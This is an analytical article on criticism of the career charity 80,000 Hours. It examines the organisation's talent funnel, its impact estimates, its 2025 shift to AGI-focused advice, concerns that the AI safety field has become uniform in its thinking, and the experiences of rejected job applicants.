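# Criticism of 80,000 Hours and its influence on the AI safety field

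## What is 80,000 Hours, and how much does it shape who works on AI safety?

80,000 Hours is a London-based non-profit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good with their work. Its name is the rough number of hours in a working life. Since 2016 it has ranked risks from artificial intelligence as the world's most pressing problem, and since 2025 it has focused its proactive effort on AI. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. Its critics, many of them in the same movement, object that it steers people towards AI with too much certainty and leaves many of its followers rejected or stranded. They also think it is too close to a few donors and to AI companies.

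How much those objections matter depends on how many careers the organisation changes. AI safety, the research and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, is a small field. In *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours*, 80,000 Hours (2026) says the field has "only a few thousand people". *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a lower figure of about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 are technical. A commenter on the EA Forum, the discussion site where much of the criticism from inside the movement appears, thought the analysis missed dozens of organisations. On either figure, anyone who moved a few hundred people into the field would have changed its make-up.

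Effective altruism as a whole has plainly shaped AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the field's trajectory as "heavily influenced" by the movement. But the movement also includes grantmakers, student groups, research institutes and many authors, so 80,000 Hours alone may not have had the same influence.

### From a video to a job

80,000 Hours had about 50 staff at the start of 2026 and spent roughly $10.4 million in 2024. It runs what people in the field call a talent funnel, a series of stages that narrow a very large audience down to a few people in particular jobs. It works this way because it assumes that impact is often "heavy-tailed", meaning that a small number of people account for a large part of the good done. It therefore tries to reach a wide range of English speakers aged 18 to 45, then focuses its limited staff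 time on those who look most promising.

A student who has never heard of effective altruism would probably first encounter 80,000 Hours on YouTube. In July 2025 its new channel, AI in Context, released a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The film had 5.1 million views, according to 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025. People spent about 375,000 hours on the organization's podcast in 2024, and its website had 6.6 million visits that year. Visits fell in 2025, after the marketing team cut back its spending. By September 2026, the website had an "AI careers" tab near the start of its main menu. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists nine AI-focused career paths before journalism, biosecurity and earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income.

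The next stage is the newsletter, which had 562,535 subscribers at the end of 2024. New subscribers get a free book. The emails lead readers to the later stages. One email, *Survey results*, summarised what AI safety employers look for in a recruit and directed readers to more than 300 AI safety roles.

Priya can apply for a one-to-one call if she wants personal advice, though most applicants do not get one. Advisers talk through a person's plans, suggest options and make introductions. They held 1,317 calls in 2024, and callers rated the calls 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness on average. The scale has stayed modest, with four advisers aiming for roughly 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025. The update also describes a trial version of a chatbot that helps people prepare for calls and explore jobs.

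Anyone can use the 80,000 Hours job board, with or without an advising call. In 2024 the board published 5,498 vacancies, which drew about 960,000 clicks. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through the board that year, counting volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. It thinks the true number may be up to three times as high, because it hears about some placements late or not at all.

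In a newer survey of 91 organisations about its job board, 80,000 Hours learned of around 181 placements that it had not known about. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people who came through the board made up about 20.8% of the top candidates. This substantial share is probably the best direct sign of the board's reach, although it covers only employers who answered a survey from a service they use. The same employers also received more weak applications through the board than in 2024.

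The last stage needs no action from Priya. In "sourcing", which 80,000 Hours now calls headhunting, a hiring manager describes a vacancy and the team sends back a list of suitable people. Between 2023 and mid-2025 the team ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which its list had made some difference, or about one for every twenty searches. The service has since grown quickly. In August 2026, Lucia De Santis wrote in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that an AI system now searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates before a human refines the list. The team had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter and had helped place more than 40 people since 2025.

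De Santis also reports that roughly half the people employers eventually hired for these roles had never been in the database, even though these employers had asked 80,000 Hours for help. This shows the limits of the funnel more clearly than the other figures do.

Headhunting placements can be roughly compared with the field's growth because headhunting concentrates on AI. The same comparison would mean little for the job board, which also lists work on global health, animal welfare and climate change. If the field grew from 400 to 1,100 full-time equivalents in three years, it added about 230 a year. The 40 headhunting placements over some twenty months amount to about 24 a year, or about a tenth of that growth. The true share of hiring is probably smaller, because organisations also replace people who leave and the estimate of the field's size is probably too low.

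### What surveys can and cannot show

Much larger numbers come from the 2024 EA Survey, a questionnaire for people in the effective altruism movement. 80,000 Hours reports that 59% of respondents named it as important for getting involved in the movement, more than named anything else. 34% named it among the biggest influences on their ability to have a positive impact, second only to personal connections. Respondents could choose several answers to each question. Some had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours' own channels, and excluding them lowers the 59% to about 53%, still the highest share.

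These results strongly support a claim about effective altruism, but they don't show what share of the AI safety workforce 80,000 Hours accounts for. The EA Survey misses machine-learning researchers who took up safety because of a doctoral supervisor and have no interest in the movement, while the 59% includes respondents who found the movement through 80,000 Hours and now work on malaria. Estimating the workforce share would require knowing what fraction of AI safety workers came through effective altruism, and whether they were as likely as other members to have relied on 80,000 Hours.

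The closest thing to a survey of how people entered the field dates from late 2020. It was run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and has an interest in the results as 80,000 Hours' main donor. Most of the roughly 200 respondents worked on, or were interested in, "longtermist" problems, which are those that bear on the far future, including AI risk. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that 80,000 Hours ranked among the most influential of 34 organisations, authors and discussion groups under several scoring methods. Others in the top tier included local and university groups and the writings of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. Under one scoring method, no single item received more than a tenth of the points.

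Rose acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. The grantmaker chose respondents because it expected their careers to do an unusual amount of good, so the answers are mostly success stories and leave out people whom the movement had put off entirely. Most of the influences date from about 2015 to 2018, before the video channel and the present version of the headhunting service existed. The survey is decent evidence that 80,000 Hours mattered to an early and well-connected group, but it provides little evidence about who has joined since.

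Newer entrants often come through fellowships. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of such programmes, found that about 80% were working in AI safety and that a number had attended two or more programmes. Dividing the credit for such a career among its influences is close to guesswork. One commenter on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* first saw a Coefficient Giving job advert on LinkedIn, then wrote to a college classmate who worked there. The classmate sent links to 80,000 Hours and two similar services. The commenter read them properly only after Coefficient Giving rejected the application, and then took a course from the training organisation BlueDot. This person could truthfully select nearly every option on a survey that allows several answers.

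### Would they have done it anyway?

The missing quantity is what would have happened without the advice (the counterfactual). Suppose that 100 people report that a call with an adviser moved them into AI safety, and that each works in the field until the same date, ten years later. Some would have entered the field without the call. The numbers below are invented.

| Without the call, they would have... | People | Years of work credited to the call | Years of work the call added |
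|---|---|---|---|
| never entered the field | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| entered two years later | 20 | 200 | 40 |
| entered at the same time by another route | 40 | 400 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 440 |

The claim in the example is more than double the true figure, even though nobody lied. The real gain could be smaller still. If the employer would otherwise have hired a runner-up who was nearly as good, the call changed who got the job but little else.

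The middle and bottom rows describe real people. MATS, a mentorship programme for new AI safety researchers, took 63 scholars in the winter of 2023–24 and asked them what they would have done if it had not existed. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that, even without the programme, 24% would most likely have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% would have done it with one. Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

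Counting 80,000 Hours' clients can also understate its influence. It lists the researcher Neel Nanda among its published stories of changed careers, and Nanda was one of the MATS mentors that winter. If 80,000 Hours deserves some credit for Nanda's career, it also deserves a little for the scholars Nanda trained, including those who had never visited its website.

80,000 Hours has had its own estimates checked, with uncomfortable results. For years its main measure of success was the "plan change", meaning a career decision that someone altered because of its work. Staff gave an ordinary significant change a score of 1 and others 0.1 or 10, then added up the scores. Open Philanthropy (2017), explaining a grant, noted that its investigator, Nick Beckstead, was "fairly confident" that at least half of the resulting total was meaningful and valuable. This supports the measure, but allows that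 up to half of the total may not have been. At the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours decided to add scores of 100 and 1,000, so one exceptional case could now outweigh a hundred ordinary ones, and an error about a few people could distort the whole total.

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, then contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review and asked more detailed questions about what they would have done otherwise. Several gave 80,000 Hours a significantly smaller role than its evaluation had. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated 80,000 Hours' influence on the changes it tracked by about a factor of two. When staff rechecked their records, five cases they had scored at 100 or more failed the new standard. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours calls this overestimate the most important error it found in 2019 and admits it was "overly credulous" about how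 easy it is to change a career, especially for people who already had ties to effective altruism and could have got help elsewhere in the movement. It remained unsure how large a correction to make.

The organisation spent about one full-time staff year building two replacements. The first was a quicker system for rating most plan changes against explicit criteria, which was not yet fully in place when 80,000 Hours described it. The second was a deeper investigation of the few cases that account for most of the expected value. Staff would no longer simply accept people's claims that 80,000 Hours had changed their plans, and a new case study template asked about other influences and what would have happened without them. Rating the top cases still took a lot of judgement. 80,000 Hours also suspected that the new system missed a substantial part of its impact, so its estimates could be too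 low as well as too high.

80,000 Hours still applies some of that caution to its recent figures, but unevenly. In the first half of 2025, its headhunting team counted 15 cases in which a search had led to someone taking a role that would probably have stayed empty. In each case, the employer had not been considering the candidate and the candidate had not applied by another route. The 142 people counted from the job board did not have to meet a similar test. They found the vacancy there, but might soon have found it elsewhere, such as on LinkedIn. Outsiders also have less to examine than they did. In *Organisational reviews*, 80,000 Hours now promises short updates every six months instead of the old long reports. The organisation also conceded that its last full review was "more positively framed than it otherwise would be" because it had kept it brief.

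Critics face the same problem. Blaming 80,000 Hours for drawing a promising biologist into AI, or for filling the field with people who think alike, means making a claim about what those people would have done without it. In the invented example, 40 of the 100 would have entered AI safety at the same time anyway, so the call cannot be why any of those 40 ended up there. A critic who measures the organisation's influence by its old plan-change totals will exaggerate the harm as much as the organisation exaggerated the good.

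80,000 Hours may also shape the field through culture, as well as through placements. After its 2019 review, it wrote that its effects on the culture of effective altruism could plausibly matter more in the long run than short-term plan changes, and that some of its outside advisers thought some of those effects were bad. It also said the effects were hard to measure. Critics of its cultural influence can cite this concern, but they have no figure for the size of the effects.

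## Has it narrowed people's choices to AI with too much confidence?

Critics tend to conflate two complaints. One is that 80,000 Hours sends its readers down the same few career paths. The other is that it is more certain of its ranking of the world's problems than the evidence allows. Either could be true without the other. For example, an adviser could be right that AI is the most pressing problem and still recommend too few ways of working on it.

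### Complaints from 2019 to 2022

In November 2019 an EA Forum user called EarlyVelcro posted *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?* in response to the main advice article on the organisation's home page, accusing it of "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". The article set aside climate change and nuclear war because plenty of people already worked on them, and gave one sentence to global health and factory farming, as areas that might suit readers who did not want to focus on the long term. That left AI and biological risks, and the article rated biological risks as less pressing. EarlyVelcro also doubted this ranking, arguing that advanced AI might be decades away, that nobody knew which safety research was useful, and that more than 99.9% of people could not do such research.

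Ben Todd, who then ran 80,000 Hours, replied that only two of the nine career paths on its priority list were directly about AI safety. Another reader found this "slightly disingenuous", since several of the other seven could help AI safety indirectly. Todd's colleague Howie conceded that readers might well conclude that AI dominated, because most of the other paths involved building up the movement's general capacity. Howie expected AI to take up less of the content over the next few years.

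The post's complaint about narrowness doesn't depend on EarlyVelcro's view of deep learning as "a bunch of brittle tools and tricks", which seven years of progress have undermined. People who shared the organisation's worries about AI made the same complaint.

In *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020), 80,000 Hours staff asked people whose work they admired to name the organisation's biggest flaws. One contributor thought that effective altruists had come to believe there were only "like 10 legitimate career paths". This person objected to the short list, though they also thought that anyone who could plausibly do technical AI safety research well should do it. Making AI safe would also take managers, writers, government officials and security specialists. And 80,000 Hours had little reason to research a path that only three people could follow, even if it was the best path for those three.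 Another contributor worried that readers took the advice "as gospel" because the organisation had "kind of cornered the market" in career advice for effective altruists.

80,000 Hours had some evidence of its own that readers were hearing a stronger message than it intended. In early 2020 Brenton Mayer, a member of staff, asked several highly engaged members of the movement how much they thought the organisation valued AI careers relative to other longtermist priorities, then asked staff for their actual views. The members' guesses were two to five times too high. They also overestimated, by about a factor of two, the share of the movement's labour that 80,000 Hours wanted to go into AI. This was an informal poll of a handful of people, and it compared AI only with other longtermist work, so it doesn't show how they thought 80,000 Hours ranked AI against work on malaria or farm animals.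 It also measures miscommunication rather than overconfidence. But it suggests that some people may have narrowed their plans further than staff would have advised.

80,000 Hours listed this impression among its mistakes and quoted EarlyVelcro's phrase as an example. It responded mildly, by publishing broader lists of problems and careers and recording a podcast episode with the researcher Ben Garfinkel that aired doubts about the focus on AI. It decided against saying bluntly that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because a similar post about earning to give had "created a much stronger meme than we intended". By July 2022 it thought its recent content had probably underemphasised AI. The staff had ranked AI first throughout, so the shifts were mostly in presentation.

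### The strategy of March 2025

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours stopped trying to strike that balance and announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It argued that AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also argued that people who started early could influence the technology's laws and norms, which were not yet settled, and that it was in a position to help more people do so. It concluded that "most of the very best ways to have impact with one's career" now involved AGI. It still did not think that everyone should work on AI, and it admitted that it was making a bet.

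The announcement and the staff's answers beneath it set out what would change.

| Part of the service | Plan from March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Existing articles and podcast episodes | Keep them online, but perhaps promote the non-AI articles less |
| Career guide | Keep it, and release a version through a commercial publisher |
| New articles | Almost none on topics unrelated to AGI |
| Podcast | About 80% on AI over two years, up from about 12 of 38 episodes in 2024 |
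| Job board | Keep listing other jobs, with a higher bar and less effort spent finding roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change |
| Research into non-AI careers | Little or none |

Staff interpreted "AI" broadly. They said they would ask "How much does this work help make AI go better?" Much of the work on pandemics and nuclear weapons still qualified under that test. Personal advising changed less than the podcast because advisers were already prioritizing people interested in AI.

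### Objections and replies

Many commenters feared for the organisation's role as a way into effective altruism. An organiser of the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago wrote that the group asked everyone who finished its introductory course to sign up for an 80,000 Hours call, but would probably stop. Another commenter said that sending students to an adviser whose advice always led to AI now felt like "a bit of a bait and switch". Someone else thought the change was an improvement, because if the staff had strong views about where their advice led, they should be open about them.

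A broad site may recruit people for AI whom a narrow one would never reach. One commenter, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, found 80,000 Hours while searching for general advice on doing good and would have skipped a site about AI careers. After years in the movement, this person was giving more to AI than to any other cause.

Whether leading with AI recruits more people into AI work depends on how many readers the site attracts and what share of them move into the field, and nobody has published either figure. If a broad site attracts 1,000 readers and moves 5% of them into AI work, it recruits 50 people. A site that leads with AI and moves 10% would need 500 readers to match that, and with 300 it would recruit only 30. The broad site would also send some people into other causes. Staff accepted that the audience might shrink, and one called the loss of newcomers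 to effective altruism "definitely a hit", but they hoped to gain older readers who responded to urgency. Website visits fell in 2025, but 80,000 Hours also cut its marketing, so the fall may not be due to the focus on AI.

Several commenters wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under a new name and keep the old one for general advice. Staff had considered a second website, which one of them suggested calling "10,000 Hours". The head of the web programme leaned against it because building an audience would take time they might not have, and the main site would go on presenting a view of the world that staff no longer believed. One commenter preferred a visible change of brand because, if 80,000 Hours still looked like a general adviser, people might assume that it had global health careers covered and not set up anything better. This had happened before, and in 2019 the organisation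 regretted not having made clear which services it would leave to others.

Some people also objected that 80,000 Hours had neither consulted the movement nor warned it. This is a weak argument against the decision, since 80,000 Hours was an independent charity and had said publicly for nine years that it ranked AI first. It is a better argument about timing, because other advice services, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, were much smaller and a few months' notice would have helped them prepare. One commenter who broadly accepted the change still wanted "more lead time".

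The staff's replies were often more candid than the announcement. The chief executive apologised for its tone and wrote, "I might be wrong about this". Chana Messinger, who had recently joined, agreed that the post "alone doesn't fully make the case" and listed ways the move could prove a mistake, including long-term damage to the movement's intellectual life. These replies show that staff still had doubts, but doubt only helps correct a mistaken strategy if something could lead the organisation to change it.

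One Forum user therefore proposed that 80,000 Hours publicly commit to returning to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models had failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours said only that staff were "planning to identify the kinds of signs" that the strategy was failing, and that the bar for changing it would be reasonably high. Until January 2026, the version of the announcement on its own site referred to "AGI by 2030". It now refers to AGI "within the next decade", and staff explain in a footnote that they think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they give neither period more than half of the probability. This version still includes the sentence about planning to identify signs, but does not list any. The organisation moved its main date back within about a year and kept the same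 strategy. That may be reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell how far the date would have to move before the strategy changed.

### How soon, and what follows for a career

The evidence in the original announcement included a forecast from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. A commenter pointed out that the forecast question was not really about AGI. A system could satisfy it by passing tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person in conversation. None of this required working on one task for days, which models in early 2025 did badly. The chief executive agreed that the question was "a mediocre proxy" and said he had included it to show how far expectations had moved. A colleague noted that the same forecast had been about 2056 to 2058 in March 2022, and it was 2030 three years later. Such a large shift is a sign of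 fast progress, but also a reason not to plan a whole working life around the predicted date.

The point about long tasks is now much weaker. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Earlier that year the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it had advanced in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil expects progress to take longer, and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published later that month. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before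 2029. Someone who accepts Erdil's figures can still call AGI by 2030 plausible, which is all that 80,000 Hours claimed, so the charge of overconfidence mostly fails on this premise.

The later steps in the argument are weaker, because short timelines don't show that one more person would help. A student who starts four years of training in 2025 would have about a year to contribute if AGI arrives in 2030, and eleven years if it arrives in 2040. An early date makes long training less valuable and experienced people who could switch immediately more valuable. The case for urgency is therefore a poor guide for many of the young people who make up much of the audience, unless they can find useful work quickly.

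Even if a risk is serious, the next recruit might do more good elsewhere. One commenter, zdgroff, who worked full-time on AI, argued that putting the risk of human extinction above every other cause seems to require longtermism, and perhaps a willingness to let small chances of enormous benefits outweigh everything else. Others replied that people don't need a philosophical theory to fear that AI might kill their children. That is true, but a third commenter recognised that it didn't answer zdgroff. The disagreement was over whether an extra person or dollar does more good on AI than on factory farming or malaria. Such comparisons are central to cause prioritisation, the ranking of problems by how much good additional effort could do. The head of the web programme thought that AI could come first without such extreme views, though it might require some concern for people who do not exist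 yet.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, argues that bringing people into the field has been, and still is, "extremely impactful". The writer has seen many such projects up close, but also works on the team that funds them, including 80,000 Hours. The argument also assumes that the recruits' work will make AI safer, which Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on the 2025 announcement, denied. Miller saw no credible path to safe AGI and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign for stopping its development. Staff at 80,000 Hours were less pessimistic and doubted that the world would stop building something so profitable, but they counted research into a workable pause as part of the new strategy. Miller thought the organisation had ranked the right problem first but was overconfident about the usefulness of AI safety careers.

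The last step in the argument is that 80,000 Hours should specialise in AI because AI is so important. One commenter argued that the movement needs an adviser that covers every cause, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate because of its reputation and experience. Another argued that the movement needs an excellent adviser on AI careers, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate for the same reasons. If both are right, the choice depends on which gap another organisation could fill sooner. This favours the critics, because a new AI service could have drawn on a growing field with plenty of money, whereas a new general adviser would have needed years to build the trust and search traffic that 80,000 Hours already had. However, the organisation had few writers, and each article about another cause took time from one about AI. The staff admitted that this was much less true of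 the job board, where listing other vacancies took little time. Their case for specialising is strong for new research but fairly weak for how the organisation presents itself to the public.

### Do people who enter by the same door think alike?

Critics outside the movement worry less about which causes lose recruits than about how AI safety is affected when so many recruits have read the same things and have the same friends. The main academic statement of this worry is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which argues that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums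 and ends up building language models at a technology company.

The study examines four parts of this culture: online community-building (which the researchers take to include career advising as well as web forums), forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions. A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), describes it as an ethnography, a close study of a group's behavior and assumptions. This method can show how an idea passes from a forum into a career and then into policy, but not how much of the agreement comes from career advice, because people who already agreed may have sought the advice out. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, such as researchers in AI ethics, who concentrate on harms that AI systems already cause. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether AI safety is more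 uniform than other young fields.

Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, made a stronger claim to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Metcalf said that well-funded recruitment draws scientists and policy specialists into "a very specific ideology" and crowds out other views. But Ahmed's remarks in the same interview suggest that people can get involved without adopting all of the movement's ideas. Ahmed said that some computer science professors had taken its money as they would any other grant, without looking into the ideas behind it. Other people told Ahmed that they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

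Later writers have mostly taken up the worry without measuring it. *Epistemic Norms* cites Ahmed and colleagues on the risk of an intellectual monoculture and on the community's reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes a code requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders could check them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building its own intellectual world, the field escaped academia's baggage but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. The closest to a measurement is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers that found safety and ethics research largely separate. A shared route of entry might produce such a gap, but one would also expect it between two fields with different questions and founders.

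Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, offers a reason why the staff's frequent admissions of doubt may not reassure outsiders. Rao thinks that effective altruism and the institutions around it express uncertainty well "within a model" but rarely doubt the model itself, and that this matters because the movement "explicitly exists to alter priorities, careers, institutions". This is a good point about career advice. 80,000 Hours can revise its date for AGI without reconsidering whether people should choose jobs by expected impact. Its ranking leaves out, for example, the particular duty a nurse may feel to the town she grew up in. But Rao is writing about a large and loosely bounded movement, and gives no evidence about what 80,000 Hours' readers come to believe.

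Some evidence suggests that people in the field disagree more than this picture allows. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 specialists about how AI might cause a catastrophe, which work would help most and what mistakes the field had made. Their answers differed more than an outsider might have guessed. The interviewer had asked them to reason from their own worldview and avoid deferring to others, which probably drew out differences that stay hidden in their everyday work.

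Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, goes further and disputes that AI safety still has a single point of entry. Olvera writes that the field has built its own recruitment programmes and that many people now join because they care about AI, with no attachment to effective altruism. Olvera says most acquaintances in the field work on specific problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls, and calls those who think AI will probably wipe out humanity "a loud minority". This is one insider's impression of colleagues, but it fits what is known about newer entrants, who often come through fellowships. Several of those programmes, however, share a main donor with 80,000 Hours.

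The choices on 80,000 Hours' website have narrowed less than its strategy might suggest. In September 2026 the site still listed engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change among its "core problems", alongside loss of control over AI and extreme concentrations of power. Most of the "emerging priorities" below them concerned AI, and the menu linked twice to "Why focus on AI". A reader who wants to work on malaria can still find a page about it, but the organisation has said it will do little or no new research on such careers, so that reader will increasingly rely on old advice.

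## What happens to people who are turned away, or whose advice later changes?

80,000 Hours tells its readers that a few jobs do far more good than the rest. Many readers believe it and spend years preparing for those jobs, but employers can hire only a small fraction of the people who apply. Missing out on one of these jobs can be worse than missing out on a job at a bank, because someone who thinks the work could help prevent a catastrophe may decide that they have nothing useful to give. Critics accuse 80,000 Hours of encouraging these hopes and doing too little for the people who are disappointed.

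### Getting a call with an adviser

Many people get their first rejection from 80,000 Hours itself, when they apply for a one-to-one call. Applications have grown much faster than the number of calls.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31% |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38% |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25% |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19% |
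| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14% |

The last column only approximates an acceptance rate. Some people apply in one year and have their call in the next, and some apply more than once. Advisers have also started offering calls to promising people who never applied, so the share is higher than an applicant's real chances. But none of this is likely to explain the fall from 31% to 14%.

Part of the fall was deliberate, because 80,000 Hours raised its bar for accepting applicants, which it says cut the number of calls by about 20%. Between the start of 2023 and mid-2025 it spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, so it was paying to attract more people while advising fewer. It has not said how many applicants came through the advertisements. In 2025 it decided that the advertisements were not bringing in its most promising users cheaply enough, and cut its marketing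 budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

Attracting so many applicants hurts those who are turned away, and the advising team anticipated this problem. Team members Niel and Michelle wrote that they hoped to speak with 1,000 people in 2023, and that one of their biggest worries was that more people would fill in the form and never get a conversation. The team passed 1,000 calls in 2022. That year it received about 4,200 more applications than it held calls, and by 2024 the difference was about 8,100.

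One commenter under their post, who described the comment as "very non-generous", argued that the calls did slightly more harm than good. They said that refusals upset people and that the calls went to well-connected applicants who needed them least, such as a doctoral student in machine learning at Cambridge. The commenter suggested choosing people by lottery, closing the form when the waiting list grew too long, or asking volunteers to give some of the advice. A member of the team replied that the website described people as they were a year or two after their call, so some had been less well placed when they applied. The team member didn't dispute that refusals caused distress, called turning people down "unquestionably the worst part of my job", and said the team had spent much of the previous year looking without success for an equally effective model that avoided it.

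Staff also stress that a refusal is weak evidence of an applicant's ability, because the form is short and advisers choose the people they think they can help, who are not always the most able. Huon Porteous, who later ran the advising team, once applied for advising and did not get a call. After the critical comment, staff rewrote the website's explanation of refusals to make these points. By 2025 the form took about ten minutes, so unsuccessful applicants lost little time. They lost more by missing the advice, especially if they knew nobody else in the field to ask.

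### A year of applications

Job applications take much more time. In February 2019 an anonymous applicant published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which listed 20 positions and the hours spent on each. None led to an offer. The applicant withdrew from three, one employer never replied, and another decided not to hire anyone. The applications took 298 hours in total, more than seven weeks of full-time work. The applicant spent 50 of those hours on a research programme at Oxford, which rejected them after a second test. They were paid for some of their time in only four of the 20 applications.

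The applicant was a very strong candidate by ordinary standards, having ranked about 16th out of 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers. To the applicant, the message from effective altruism seemed to be that it desperately needed people, but "we meant capable people. Not you." The applicant admitted in the post that nobody had actually said this.

80,000 Hours was only partly responsible for the applicant's expectations. The applicant accepted blame for thinking these jobs would be easy to get, but said the impression was easy to form after reading most of the organisation's advice and talking to dozens of people at conferences. Employers' personalised invitations to apply had also seemed more promising than they were. 80,000 Hours had emailed the applicant about jobs at effective altruist organisations, but never about jobs in biosecurity, one of the applicant's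 other main options.

Much of the confusion came from the phrase "talent gaps". 80,000 Hours had used it to argue that the movement's most important problems lacked people with particular skills, but many readers thought it meant that any capable person would find work. 80,000 Hours published a clarification in November 2018, too late for many of them. Howie, the staff member who had answered earlier complaints about the focus on AI, wrote under the 2019 post that the term had caused a lot of confusion and that "it's partly our fault". He said the real shortage was of "very specific skill sets".

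In April 2019 a contractor who was about to join the staff went further, writing that most people's best options lay outside explicitly effective altruist organisations. 80,000 Hours featured those organisations too heavily because its staff knew them best. The contractor also thought that readers were treating the site as a single ranking of careers and judging themselves by how high they could get. A job someone has no chance of getting shouldn't count against them, so each reader needs a personal list of the options open to them. This advice is sensible, but hard to take in from a website that prominently ranks problems and careers for everyone.

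Commenters on the 2019 post described both worse and better experiences. A recent graduate of a leading university had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months and said this had worsened their depression and anxiety. Another person described a year and a half of severe depression while trying to find a place in the movement. But someone who applied for about ten roles in 2018 and got a job found none of the processes especially aggravating and was paid for much of the work. This person added that a hedge fund had once required as much time as the longest of these processes, without pay.

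Money affects who can keep applying. One successful applicant, who had started with more than $10,000 in savings and could have moved back in with their parents, thought the movement was losing people without savings or a parental home to return to. If so, long hiring rounds harm the field as well as the applicants.

### Is it any easier to get a job in AI safety?

Many of the jobs on the 2019 list were in general research or in running the movement. The evidence on AI safety is more recent but no more encouraging. In April 2024 a job seeker using the pseudonym Ávila reported 18 rejections in *On failing to get EA jobs*, 12 of them from effective altruist organisations. Ávila had applied mostly for early-career work in AI safety and had usually failed in the first round. One internship programme had told applicants that it could take 20 people out of 600, or about 3%. By June Ávila had received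 about nine more rejections and three offers. Ávila blames nobody for the rejections, and the later offers show that an account of a failed job search can depend heavily on when it is written.

In September 2023, the 80,000 Hours advisers took questions on the EA Forum in *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*. Someone who had applied to at least five AI safety fellowships said the programs had between 6 and 31 applicants for each place. Hoskin and the other advisers agreed that there were too few jobs and mentors, and that some people who tried to enter technical AI safety would never get a job in it. They said the shortage of mentors made it less valuable for one more person to try, but they still thought it was often worth trying for someone with the right abilities. They recommended a doctorate or a few years in industry over the fellowships.

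These figures come from individual programmes and applicants, so they don't give an acceptance rate for the whole field in 2025 or 2026. Neither does the finding that about 80% of fellowship alumni work in AI safety, because it leaves out everyone who failed to get a fellowship. Most of the competition may be for the fellowships themselves. Complaints have continued. The EA Forum's *Rejections* page lists posts from August and September 2026 on how AI safety fellowships should word their rejection letters, and a "postmortem" of an attempt to switch into the field.

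A September 2025 post on the same list was for people who had failed to get any of the jobs they found through 80,000 Hours. It described readers who had turned down other options, completed fellowships and ended up unemployed with "very weird niche skills". Its writer, who had also been rejected many times, urged them to spend about five years building skills elsewhere and then try again. One example was a psychology graduate who failed to get several roles, retrained in data science, worked as a consultant for three years and later became a research director at a think tank that serves animal advocates.

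That is good advice if the jobs will still be there in five years. According to the post, AGI might arrive before then, but even people who expect it soon rarely think this is more likely than not. But 80,000 Hours has built its strategy around the possibility, so its readers have more reason than most to feel that they can't wait.

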